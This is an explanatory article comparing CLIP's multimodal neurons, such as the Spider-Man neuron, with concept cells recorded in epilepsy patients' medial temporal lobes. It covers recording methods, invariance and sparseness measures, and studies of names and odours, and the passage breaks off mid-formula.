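# CLIP's Multimodal Neurons and the Concept Cells of the Human Medial Temporal Lobe

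## The two kinds of neuron and the claim that they are alike

Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to one or a few particular people, places or things across very different pictures, and sometimes to their written names. They lie in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex. Neuroscientists associate the MTL mainly with memory. Multimodal neurons are units inside CLIP, an artificial neural network for matching images with captions that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Some of them likewise respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and images of words.

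In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) described cells in epilepsy patients that each fired in response to pictures of one celebrity, including a cell for the actress Halle Berry. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) compared that cell with a neuron from CLIP and reported that artificial networks contain similar neurons.

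### The comparison of 2021

The article opens with a display of three neurons and three sorts of stimulus. Its content comes to this:

| | Halle Berry cell | CLIP neuron 244 | Inception v1 neuron 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | hippocampus of a patient | last convolutional layer of the CLIP model RN50x4 | an earlier image-recognition network |
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | people's faces |
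| Drawings | sketches of her | Spider-Man comics, spider icons | no significant response |
| Images of words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and other words | no significant response |

The right-hand column is there for contrast. The new finding in 2021 was that a single unit could respond to the same person in photographs, drawings and written words. Image networks had contained units that detect faces in photographs for years.

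The two left-hand columns match less neatly than the layout suggests. The human cell's column concerns one woman, while the CLIP neuron's column concerns a comic-book hero, an animal and the word for the animal. Spider-Man also makes the first two rows easy to satisfy, because artists draw him in the same suit that actors wear, so a unit tuned to the look of the suit would respond in both. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the response to words. Readers also cannot inspect the original human stimuli. For copyright reasons, Quian Quiroga and colleagues had to print look-alike pictures in place of those they had shown, and Goh and colleagues then replaced these with sharper substitutes.

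According to the article's list of contributions, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that most activated CLIP's neurons. Nick Cammarata then drew the connection to the brain, which became the framing of the whole article. Goh and colleagues report no experiment in which CLIP and the patients saw the same pictures, and no measure that scored both.

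"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" suggests further pairs: a CLIP neuron for Donald Trump might correspond to a human cell that responded to Bill Clinton, and a Star Wars neuron to a human cell that responded to characters from those films. The paper reports no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, the subject of the best-known human cell, but it does report one for the television series *Friends* that fires for her. OpenAI's announcement of the work went further. It claimed a "remarkable resemblance" between the Spider-Man neuron and the Halle Berry cell, and suggested that abstraction may be a common mechanism of natural and synthetic vision.

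Goh and colleagues quote Quian Quiroga as saying that such cells lie at the end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual information". His full phrase was "conceptual memory-related information", which they give in a note, explaining that they left out the part about memory because it was less relevant to them. Memory is the main point for the neuroscientists, since the cells are in a region that people need for forming new memories but largely not for seeing.

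### How researchers record single neurons in people

Researchers may not implant electrodes in healthy people just to study their neurons, so the human recordings come from patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014). Surgeons can help some of these patients by removing the tissue where the seizures begin, but they have to locate it first. If scalp recordings and brain scans are not enough, they insert thin, flexible probes called depth electrodes at the suspected sites and wait for seizures. The patient stays on the ward for a few days to a couple of weeks, which leaves time for experiments.

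The clinical contacts on such a probe register the summed activity of large groups of cells. To record single neurons, researchers run platinum-iridium wires 40 micrometres thick through the probe's hollow core so that they protrude 3 to 5 millimetres beyond its tip. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes the usual model, the Behnke-Fried electrode, which dates from the late 1990s and carries eight of these micro-wires. Quian Quiroga and colleagues stress that doctors chose the electrode sites on clinical criteria alone, so the experimenters worked with whatever neurons the wires happened to reach.

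Each wire picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of several neighbouring neurons, along with noise from neurons further away. Software separates the spikes by a procedure called spike sorting. It filters the signal to a frequency band in which spikes stand out (for example, 300 to 3,000 hertz), marks every pulse that rises above a threshold derived from the noise, describes the shape of each pulse by a few numbers, and groups pulses with similar shapes. A group that seems to come from one neuron is called a single unit. A group is called a multi-unit if the signal is too weak to tell several neurons apart. Both count as recorded units, and 650 of the 993 units in the 2005 experiment were multi-units.

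Rey and colleagues give an example that shows how much the results depend on the sorting. In 16 minutes, one wire in a patient's left hippocampus recorded 17,439 spikes. One unit, with 4% of them, responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with 1%, responded to the Taj Mahal, but this response is not visible in the unsorted spikes. Good sorting thus reveals cells that are almost silent for the rest of the session, but the evidence for such a cell can consist of fewer than 200 pulses that an algorithm has assigned to it.

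The experiment begins with a screening session of about half an hour, in which the patient looks at some 100 pictures on a laptop. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order, and the patient presses a key to indicate whether it shows a person. The set contains celebrities, landmarks and animals, and often the patient's own friends and relatives, because familiar subjects draw more responses. The researchers analyse the data at once and within a few hours hold a second session built around the pictures that drew responses. They therefore test each neuron on only a hundred or so images, and Rey and colleagues put the number of neurons in the MTL at about a billion.

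### What a neuron is in CLIP

CLIP has an image side and a text side. In the models that matter here, the image side is a ResNet, a standard type of convolutional network, and it turns a picture into a list of numbers. The text side is a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and it turns a caption into another list. OpenAI trained the two sides together on images and captions from the internet so that a picture scores high with its own caption and low with others. A user can then sort pictures into categories that the model never had as labels by writing a caption for each category and seeing which scores highest.

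A convolutional layer consists of many filters. Each filter is a set of weights that the network slides across the output of the layer below, producing one number at each position. These numbers form a map of the picture, with high values where the filter detects what it is tuned to and low values elsewhere. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, while others call the whole map a neuron (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). Goh and colleagues use the second meaning. Their neuron 244 is one channel of the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. They report that 64 neurons make up 2.5% of this layer, which implies a total of about 2,560.

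A map is not yet a response that one could set beside a firing rate. CLIP has to shrink it in any case, since the comparison with a caption needs plain lists. An attention layer does this: it gives every position in the picture a weight and adds up the channel's values under those weights, which leaves one number per channel. Write x for the list of these numbers and t for the output of the text side. If one ignores where in the picture things are, the matching score then has approximately the form

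score = (xᵀ W t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where W is a table of learned weights and the denominator divides out the lengths of the two lists. For a given caption, W t contains one weight for each channel. An active channel therefore counts for or against the caption, and this is what gives sense to the question of what a single channel stands for.

Activations have no natural unit, so Goh and colleagues measure them from zero, in standard deviations of the neuron's activation across the dataset. When they study single neurons closely, they also look at negative values, which the network sets to zero at the next step. The Trump neuron, for instance, goes strongly negative for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Biological neurons have no close equivalent, because a spike count cannot fall below zero, and if a cell hardly fires at rest, its firing rate has little room to drop when a picture suppresses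 it.

The researchers used three methods to find out what a neuron responds to. The first was to collect dataset examples, the images in a large collection that activate the neuron most. The second was feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it by optimization until it activates the neuron strongly, producing a synthetic picture of what the neuron is tuned to. The third was to render English words as images and note which ones activated the neuron most strongly. For some neurons, the researchers also sampled weak and negative activations, which required checking millions of images, far more than a patient could view.

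Goh and colleagues use "multimodal" for neurons on CLIP's image side alone. When they write that a neuron responds to text, they mean letters in a picture, so both "modes" reach the neuron as pixels. Goh and colleagues suggest that the link to the text side might be compared with a human neuron's response to a spoken name, but they find it less interesting because CLIP is trained to make that link.

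### Invariance, selectivity, sparseness and the grandmother cell

Invariance means that a neuron responds similarly to stimuli that look or sound different but have the same meaning. Quian Quiroga and colleagues use the word in a fairly weak sense, in which the unit must respond mainly to different pictures of one individual or object, "albeit not necessarily uniquely". Selectivity means that the neuron responds to few of the subjects presented. A neuron can have one property without the other. One that fires at every face, from any angle, is invariant but doesn't distinguish between people. If a neuron fires at a single photograph of Halle Berry and at no other picture of her, it is selective but not invariant. The claim about both concept cells and CLIP is that some neurons have both properties.

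Sparseness has two measures. A neuron's lifetime sparseness is the share of pictures it responds to, and a picture's population sparseness is the share of neurons that respond to it. Even if a neuron responds to very few pictures, many other neurons may also respond to one of them, so a highly selective neuron need not be the only one for its subject.

The idea of a neuron that does stand alone, called a "grandmother cell", is older than any of these recordings. Gross traced its history in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002). Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin told his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who found about 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", in photograph, caricature or abstraction. The surgeon removed these neurons from the brain of Portnoy, the Philip Roth character plagued by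 his mother. Afterwards Portnoy remembered the blintzes he had eaten but not who had cooked them. The surgeon then went on to study grandmother cells.

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. He predicted single neurons for faces, hands, places and emotional expressions, which he called gnostic units, and placed them in areas of the cortex whose loss would destroy the matching kind of recognition. Gross considers gnostic units and grandmother cells virtually identical, but Barwich (2019) argues in *The Value of Failure in Science* that the two concepts imply different processes. She also finds the grandmother cell too vague to test, because it was never clear whether it should respond to any grandmother or only one's own, or whether it should respond to voice and smell as well as sight.

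This vagueness still causes confusion. Kubska and Kamiński argue that concept cells differ from grandmother and gnostic cells because they respond to meaning rather than visual similarity. That distinction fits the later, mostly visual use of "grandmother cell", but Gross notes that the grandmother cell was originally conceived as multimodal, and Lettvin's neurons did respond to abstractions. Exclusiveness is a better criterion. In the strict sense, a grandmother cell responds to only one concept and is sufficient by itself to represent it. Lettvin's 18,000 cells don't meet the second condition, although one can read them as spare copies.

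Few neuroscientists defend the strict version. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells and can cite Horace Barlow and Jeffrey Bowers in support, but he counts Quian Quiroga among the idea's vigorous opponents. Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave their reasons in 2005. Some of the units they recorded responded to more than one person, and a half-hour session could test only a tiny portion of what a neuron might respond to. Also, if each cell responded to only one subject, a set of a hundred pictures would almost never include it. They did find subjects that cells responded to, so each cell probably responds to several.

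### What Goh and colleagues warned against

Goh and colleagues think the name "grandmother neuron" does not fit CLIP's neurons, because these are associative. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and one for morning fires for pictures of breakfast. The researchers also consider "concept neuron" risky, since the term might lead people to read too much into artificial units. They prefer to think of each neuron as a visual version of a topic feature.

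In work on language, a word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes it from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A topic feature is a quantity that is high for all the words of one subject area. A neuron that worked like a topic feature would respond to Trump, his slogans and his vice-president because captions and articles mention them together. Goh and colleagues describe such a neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is merely the highest peak.

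"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also notes that the vast majority of people CLIP can recognize have no dedicated neuron; the model represents them with combinations of neurons. OpenAI's announcement gives a similar example. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, yet the researchers could find neither a neuron for the city nor a simple combination of neurons that represented it. The Spider-Man neuron is therefore real but not representative of how CLIP stores what it has learned.

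The first of these caveats also applies to human cells, which can respond to associated concepts. Rey and colleagues mention units that responded both to Jennifer Aniston and to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, or to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Associative responses distinguish CLIP's neurons from the textbook grandmother cell, but how much CLIP's neurons differ in this respect from the cells researchers have recorded depends on how broad the associations are in each.

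### Where the likeness has to be tested

Three matching rows in a display are not enough to show that the two kinds of neuron are alike. The claim also depends on how far the invariance extends, since some human cells respond to a spoken name, which CLIP's image side cannot receive. It depends on how selective the neurons are, including how often they respond to pictures that should leave them silent. Where a neuron responds to several things, we also need to know what those things have in common. Luke Skywalker and Yoda share a film but look nothing alike, whereas a spider and Spider-Man share a word and a web, so meaning, habitual association and visual resemblance all have to be considered.

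Two neurons can also respond alike but differ in how they form and what they do. CLIP's neurons formed over long training on captions, while patients had cells that responded to experimenters they had just met. CLIP uses its neurons to match pictures with text. The human cells fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, later than the visual areas that send them input, and according to most accounts they play a part in memory. A broader comparison would test whether a whole model's activity predicts activity in the hippocampus, instead of looking for matching pairs of neurons.

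Feucht, in the lecture notes she wrote with Bau, doubts that the analogy was a good idea. Feucht and Bau expect CLIP to map images to their meanings, because its training task requires it, but they find it surprising that some of these meanings are each represented by one neuron. Their objection usefully separates the claim that CLIP represents a concept from the claim that a single neuron does, since a network could represent Spider-Man without any neuron 244. They also call the Halle Berry cells somewhat contentious and report that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 paper, has come to doubt that line of work. If he is right, the claim about human neurons needs testing as much as the claim about CLIP's.

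## Responding to one person across photographs, drawings and names

In earlier recordings from humans, Quian Quiroga and colleagues had seen one unit respond only to three completely different images of Bill Clinton, another only to the Beatles, and others only to cartoons from *The Simpsons* or to pictures of the basketball player Michael Jordan. They designed the 2005 experiment to search for such units systematically and to measure how consistently they responded to different pictures of the same subject.

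### The experiment of 2005

The data come from eight patients and 21 testing sessions. In the screening sessions, the researchers showed an average of 94 pictures. They then collected three to eight pictures of each person, place or thing that had drawn a response from at least one unit, varying clothing, size and viewpoint as much as they could. If too few pictures had drawn a significant response, they used those that had drawn the strongest responses. A testing session contained 89 pictures on average and covered about 14 people, places or things in several views, along with single pictures of assorted faces, houses and animals. In 18 of the 21 sessions, the patients also saw written names on the screen.

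The researchers counted each unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median across the picture's six presentations. A unit counted as responding to the picture if this median was at least two and exceeded the unit's average count before pictures appeared by more than five standard deviations. A single burst of firing was not enough, because the median could reach two only if at least three of the six presentations produced two or more spikes. Of the 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture.

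A response to one photograph of Halle Berry does not yet amount to a response to Halle Berry. The researchers therefore gave each responsive unit a second test, which uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), a standard way to measure how well a signal separates two classes. Suppose a unit had responded to a picture of Berry. The researchers set a very high threshold and lowered it step by step. At each level they noted the hit rate, which is the share of Berry pictures whose spike count exceeded the threshold, and the false positive rate, which is the share of all other pictures whose count did. Plotting the hit rate against the false positive rate gives a curve, and the area under this curve, the ROC area, lies between 0 and 1. It equals

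A = P(r_B > r_O) + ½ P(r_B = r_O)

where r_B is the response to a randomly chosen picture of Berry and r_O the response to a randomly chosen other picture. A unit that always fires more for Berry scores 1, and a unit that fires without regard to her scores about 0.5.

With only a handful of pictures per person, a fairly high score can arise by luck. The researchers therefore drew 99 random sets, each with as many pictures as the real one, and computed the area for each. They called a unit invariant only if the real set beat all 99, which would happen by luck about once in a hundred times. Fifty-one units passed. Of these, 38 responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a kind of food. Their ROC areas ran from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. The units were spread unevenly over the MTL:

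| Region | Responsive units | Invariant units | Units that also responded to the written name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 60 | 27 | 6 |
| Amygdala | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 51 | 8 |

A unit can count as "invariant" in the 2005 paper without responding equally to every picture of its subject, or even responding to all of them, because the ROC area depends on the order of the responses and not on their size. For example, a unit that fires at four of seven pictures of a person, and is silent for the other three and for 80 pictures of other things, would have an ROC area of 0.79. This is within the range of the 51 units, and a random set of seven pictures would almost never match it.

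Responses to written names were much rarer than invariance across pictures. Only eight of the 132 responsive units (6%) responded to a person and to that person's name but not to other names. The true share may be a little higher, because three sessions contained no names. Still, the Halle Berry cell, which Goh and colleagues display as their example from the human brain, is one of a small minority of the responsive units. The share was higher in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), where 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name.

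### Jennifer Aniston, Halle Berry and the Sydney Opera House

The best-known unit, in the left posterior hippocampus, fired at all seven photographs that showed Jennifer Aniston alone and hardly at all at the other 80 pictures. It averaged 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after one of the seven appeared, compared with 0.02 spikes in the 700 milliseconds before a picture. It fired more for each of the seven than for any other picture, which gives an ROC area of 1.00.

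This perfect score depends on which photographs count as pictures of Aniston. The unit did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues classed these with the other pictures. The score would have been lower if they had counted them as pictures of Aniston.

The Halle Berry cell, in the right anterior hippocampus of another patient, is better evidence for an abstract response because the session included pictures that shared a feature with those of Berry but did not show her. The cell fired at a drawing of Berry but not at other drawings. It fired at photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, whom she had recently played in a film, but not at images of Catwoman that did not show Berry. According to Scientific American, it responded to the masked Catwoman if the patient knew that it was Berry. Neither the drawing style nor the costume can therefore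 explain the response. The cell also fired at the letters "Halle Berry", which share no outline, colour or texture with a face. The cell's ROC area was 0.99.

In a third recording, possibly from a third patient, a multi-unit in the left anterior hippocampus responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated them as one landmark, which gave an ROC area of 0.97. The unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower".

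The response thus matched what the patient believed the building to be. However, the patient presumably mixed up the two buildings because they look alike, so resemblance alone could explain the response to the photographs, though not the response to the words. But since this was a multi-unit, one neuron may have responded to buildings of a certain shape and a neighbouring one to the name. The case is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than for the Halle Berry cell, where the spikes appeared to come from one neuron.

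### Spoken names

Written names are still visual, so Quian Quiroga and several co-authors also tested spoken names in *Explicit encoding of multimodal percepts by single neurons in the human brain* (2009). As Roy recounts, they presented three pictures of each person who had triggered a response, along with the person's written and spoken name. A neuron in the left anterior hippocampus responded to all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to both forms of her name. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, but to no other written or spoken name. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein, and to no other picture, text or sound. The researchers' own Scientific American article, *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, also describes a neuron that responded to pictures of Luke Skywalker and to his written and spoken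 name.

Rey and colleagues mention in their 2014 review of these recordings that a computer-synthesized voice pronounced the names. This matters because viewers know Winfrey's voice from television, so a recording of her could have activated the neuron simply as a familiar sound. A synthetic voice pronouncing her name has only the name in common with her.

Some neurons also responded to people who were not famous. National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* reports that the experimenters tested responses to themselves. They found neurons that responded to one experimenter in particular, again by sight, written name and spoken name, although the patients had met the experimenters only a day or two earlier.

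### Whether a cell distinguishes two pictures of the same person

A neuron that responds to seven photographs of one actress may still respond differently from one photograph to the next. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the visual area that projects directly to the MTL, usually prefer one object but fire more for some views of it than for others, so an observer could use the firing to tell the views apart. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, tested whether MTL neurons do the same. They showed each picture 30 times because six presentations had been too few for such a comparison.

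Researchers recorded from six patients at a hospital in Buenos Aires. They used five stimuli for each person or other subject: three pictures, the written name and the name spoken by a synthetic voice. Of 450 recorded units, 35 responded to a total of 47 subjects. One unit in the left hippocampus increased its firing from about 4 spikes per second to about 14 in response to each of the five stimuli for the actor Jackie Chan. Another unit responded to all five stimuli for an Argentine television host but not to pictures of a cat or to the word *gato*, written or spoken.

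For 36 of the 47 subjects, or 77%, the three pictures drew significantly more spikes than random pictures of other subjects. A unit that responded to one picture of a person responded to another picture of the same person with a probability of 0.78. This figure might have been inflated because one of the three pictures came from the screening session, where the unit had already responded to it, but the probability was still 0.75 with only the new pictures.

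Units again responded to names less often than to pictures. They responded to the written name for 38% of the subjects and to the spoken name for 45%. For 28%, the unit passed the picture test and responded to both forms of the name. These cases were significantly more common in the hippocampus than in the amygdala, although the two regions did not differ in their responses to pictures. Rey and colleagues consider this consistent with the 2009 results.

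To test whether a unit responded the same way to two stimuli, the researchers compared how strongly it fired and how soon it began firing. They then shuffled the trials between the two stimuli 1,000 times and checked whether the real difference was unusually large compared with the differences in the shuffled data. The table gives the share of pairs with a significant difference, counting only pairs in which both stimuli produced a response.

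| Pair of stimuli for the same subject | Different strength | Different timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

In a second analysis, the researchers again found that the firing usually did not depend on which picture of a person the patient was looking at. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of a person's pictures was on the screen from the number of spikes in a single trial. It beat chance for only seven of the 35 units. For a unit that responded to the Argentine celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three pictures. When a classifier only had to distinguish a subject the unit responded to from one it didn't respond to, it beat chance for 33 of the 35 units. Rey and colleagues call this code nearly binary because a unit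 either fires at about its full strength or stays close to its baseline.

A unit that responds with similar strength to different pictures of one person may also respond with similar strength to different people. Rey and colleagues compared their data with earlier recordings of units that had responded to pictures of different people. In those recordings, response strength differed in 14% of the pairs, which is not significantly different from the 20% for two pictures of one person. The strength of such a unit's firing can therefore show that one of its subjects has appeared, but usually not which subject or which picture. Identifying those would require looking at which other cells are active.

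Responses to names started later than responses to pictures. For spoken names, one reason is that a name takes time to pronounce. Rey and colleagues attribute the differences between responses to pictures and names to the very different signals that reach the MTL from the cortex when a person sees a face, reads a name or hears it. They estimate that the sets of cells activated by two pictures of Bill Clinton would overlap by about 80%, while those activated by a picture and his written name would overlap by about 40%. They also suggest that this difference may help people remember whether they saw an event, read about it or heard of it.

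The story in which a person appears seems to affect a unit's response even less than the picture does. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) reports that, in 97% of cases, a unit's response to a person or place did not differ significantly between two stories that patients were learning.

### Smells

Most recently, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) extended this work to smell in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recording 2,416 units in 17 patients in Bonn. The patients smelled 15 odours and an odourless control eight times each, and in half of the trials chose the odour's name from four options. In 20 of the 27 sessions, they afterwards looked at pictures of matching objects, such as an orange for the smell of orange.

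One neuron in the amygdala fired at the smell of banana, at a picture of a banana and at the written word "banana". The researchers tested the word using trials in which the patient had smelled something else and "banana" was one of the wrong answers, so the smell of banana could not have caused the response. There was weaker evidence that the neuron also responded to the smells of orange and anise. Another neuron responded to liquorice in all three forms, and to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets. This neuron resembles a concept cell but isn't one by the usual definition, because it was in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, which is outside the MTL.

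These two examples are more striking than the wider evidence. Of 1,856 neurons recorded in both tasks, 321 changed their firing with the odour, 185 with the picture and 66 with both, about twice the 32 or so expected if the two properties were unrelated. But a neuron that distinguishes between odours and between pictures need not respond to the same thing in both senses. Kehl and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to identify odours from the activity of many neurons and tested it on pictures, then did the reverse. This worked in both directions with neurons from the amygdala, in only one with neurons from the piriform cortex, and in neither with neurons from the hippocampus or entorhinal cortex. The Buenos Aires study of names, by contrast, found the strongest result in the hippocampus.

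Kehl and colleagues note that they did not ask the patients to imagine odours, so they cannot rule out that a picture of a banana made the patient imagine its smell. The same doubt applies in principle to names, since a person who hears "Oprah Winfrey" may well picture her face. The cell would then be responding to the name indirectly, through the imagined picture. It would still differ from an ordinary visual neuron, but "multimodal" would describe it less literally.

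Another finding from Bonn supports the view that the Sydney Opera House unit responded to what the patient believed. Patients named odours correctly in 74% of trials, and in the rest the odour they reported differed from the real one. The researchers trained one classifier to identify the real odour and another to identify the patient's answer, and repeated the analysis with 1,000 random selections of neurons. With hippocampal neurons, the patient's answer was easier to predict in 69% of selections and the real odour in 27%. With neurons from the piriform cortex, the real odour was easier to predict in 76% and the patient's answer in 22%. Similarity between odours cannot easily explain this reversal, because neurons in both regions were responding to the same odours.

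### Spider-Man in photographs, comics and words

Goh and colleagues report that CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to more than the stimuli in the display. It also responds to Peter Parker, the hero's everyday identity, and to photographs, drawings and text about heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics. The neuron therefore responds to more than the suit, since a detector for the suit alone would miss Parker out of costume and most of the villains.

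The CLIP neuron responds to a character no matter who plays or draws him, whereas the Halle Berry cell responded to the actress and not to other women dressed as Catwoman. A CLIP neuron that behaved like the Berry cell would respond to one of the actors in any role, but not to the others, even when they wore the suit.

The two studies also differ in where they started. Quian Quiroga and colleagues started from a person, chose pictures of that person and counted how many drew a response. Goh and colleagues started from the Spider-Man neuron's dataset examples and worked out what these had in common. If the examples include photographs, comics and printed words, the neuron does respond to all three. But they exclude pictures of Spider-Man that fail to activate the neuron, and such misses lower a unit's score in the ROC test. For the Trump neuron, Goh and colleagues did start from the person.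 They searched Google Images for public figures giving a speech at a microphone and measured how strongly each one's photographs activated the neuron. But because the photographs were all of a single kind, the test measured differences between people more than invariance across media.

CLIP seems to have learned to respond to printed words as a by-product of its training. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or book cover, which is probably why reading helped the model match pictures with captions.

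Some neurons appear to respond to the meaning of printed words as well as the shapes of their letters. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", which have no common spelling that would explain the response. Another, which Goh and colleagues associate with positivity, responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to "Congratulations", the German "Gratulieren", the Spanish "Felicidades" and the Indonesian "Selamat". CLIP's training data were supposed to be in English only. The researchers leave open whether more text in other Latin-script languages got into the data, or whether a model that has already learned the alphabet can learn a language from few examples.

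"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing activates the neurons for the corresponding region, much as a flag or a typical building would, but CLIP assigns the same meaning whatever the word is. This limit alone does not distinguish CLIP from a human reader. A patient who had never learned Chinese would presumably have no cell that fired at a celebrity's name in Chinese characters, though the patient could still respond to the name when somebody spoke it.

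CLIP responds to the spelling of words as well as their meaning. Some neurons in the last layer are tuned to strings of letters such as "-ing", and their activation falls roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce that string. Goh and colleagues rendered whole words as images, took the model's activations, subtracted the average over 10,000 English words and looked for the words with the most similar results. The neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". Those of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", and those of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "PlayStation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". A response to the printed word "spider" could therefore come from its letters, its meaning or both. A response to several words that look different but belong to the same subject, like the yellow neuron's, is better evidence that a neuron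 responds to meaning.

### What "multimodal" means in each case

In neuroscience, a modality is usually a sense. The Oprah Winfrey neuron is multimodal in this sense because it responds to sights and sounds, and the banana neuron is multimodal because it responds to sights and a smell. The 2005 evidence does not show that the Halle Berry cell is multimodal in this way, because the patient saw all the stimuli, which were photographs, a drawing and the letters of her name. In machine learning, by contrast, images and text are two modalities because they are two kinds of data, and Goh and colleagues use the word this way.

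The Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man neuron each respond to pictures of a subject and to related printed words. CLIP's image side receives words only as pixels, so the two responses to print are comparable in that both depend on reading. The experiments that tested concept cells with speech and smell have no counterpart for CLIP's image side.

Reading also works differently in the two systems when a picture contains both an object and a word. Goh and colleagues showed CLIP a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" pasted over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A person would see a meerkat with writing on it. This result comes from the whole model, not a single neuron, and CLIP does have neurons specific to print. But it fits the contrast with the cells recorded in Buenos Aires, whose responses to a written name often differed in strength or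 timing from their responses to a face.

CLIP also takes in captions, which reach it as strings of characters rather than pictures of letters. The caption "Spider-Man" presumably gives neuron 244 a large weight in the matching score. Goh and colleagues computed which text best matched some of the neurons. For the surprise neuron, which responds to "OMG!" in a picture, that text consisted of words of shock and surprise. A neuron for silly expressions responds most to pouting "duckface" selfies and peace signs, and both terms appear in the captions that match it best.

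The link to captions could count as a second modality, comparable to hearing a name. Goh and colleagues are right that CLIP's training makes this link predictable. Once a channel responds to Spider-Man, CLIP can match images to captions better by giving that channel weight whenever a caption mentions him. The training objective doesn't specify such a channel or the ability to read, so the discoveries on the image side were less predictable.

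However, the predictability of CLIP's link between names and images is a weak argument against its likeness to the brain. People constantly hear names while looking at the faces that go with them, so one would expect their brains to link the two as well, yet nobody concludes that the Oprah Winfrey neuron is uninteresting. If CLIP's link is a poor match for the brain's link between faces and heard names, the reason has to lie in how CLIP's link works.

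The Oprah Winfrey neuron fires when the patient hears her name, even with no picture on the screen, whereas CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, neuron 244, receives no input from the text side. A closer counterpart to the human cell would be a unit that either a picture or a caption could activate on its own. CLIP has such units in its final output, two lists of numbers for the image and the text that it compares entry by entry, but the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied come before that point. If a user types "Spider-Man" into the text side, CLIP changes how much neuron 244 counts towards the image-text matching score, but the neuron's value still depends only on the picture.

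## How selective and how sparse the responses are

The Jennifer Aniston unit fired at seven photographs of the actress and hardly at all at 80 other pictures. Those 80 pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognize, so the result doesn't show how many other subjects would have made the unit fire. Researchers can't show a patient everything she knows, but they can estimate how many subjects a unit responds to by counting the units that responded to at least one picture and those that responded to none. They can test CLIP on millions of images, but they have to decide what counts as a response.

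### Counting responses

Suppose an experimenter shows S stimuli to N neurons and sets a threshold for a response. Let x_js be 1 if neuron j responds to stimulus s and 0 if it does not. Then

lifetime sparseness of neuron j = (1/S) Σ_s x_js

population sparseness for stimulus s = (1/N) Σ_j x_js

A low value means a sparse response. The fraction of stimuli that a neuron responds to, averaged over all neurons, equals the fraction of neurons that a stimulus activates, averaged over all stimuli. This is because both averages count the same responses and divide by N × S, the number of neurons times the number of stimuli. Researchers can therefore use an estimate of how often a typical cell responds to estimate how many cells a typical picture activates. However, a population with a few neurons that respond often and many that never respond can have the same average as one in which every neuron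 responds equally rarely.

A threshold suits cells that are nearly silent until the right picture appears. It suits CLIP less well, since its activations vary continuously. A graded measure named after Treves and Rolls needs no threshold. If r_s is a neuron's average response to stimulus s, then

a_TR = (Σ_s r_s / S)² / (Σ_s r_s² / S)

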